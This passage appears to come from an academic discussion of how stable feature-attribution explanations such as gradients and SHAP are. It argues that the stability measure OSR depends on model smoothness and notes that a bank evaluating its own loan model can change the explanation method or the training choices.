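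OSR doesn't remove this dependence. Two inputs on either side of the tie can have almost the same output, so they count as similar under any reasonable δ even though their gradients differ completely. OSR would therefore rank the gradient above SHAP on the linear function and below it near the tie. The theorem of Khan and colleagues supports the same conclusion, since its limit on the change in SHAP values is proportional to a constant that describes the model's smoothness.

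A developer choosing an explanation method for many future models can at best learn how it performs on average and how much its performance varies between models. A bank that uses one model to assess loans has a simpler task, because it can test its chosen method on that model. An erratic explanation is just as bad for a loan applicant whether the method or the model causes it. If the test result is poor, the bank can change the method or the model, since training choices as simple as the higher learning rate used by Mehrpanah and colleagues can make a network's gradients much steadier.
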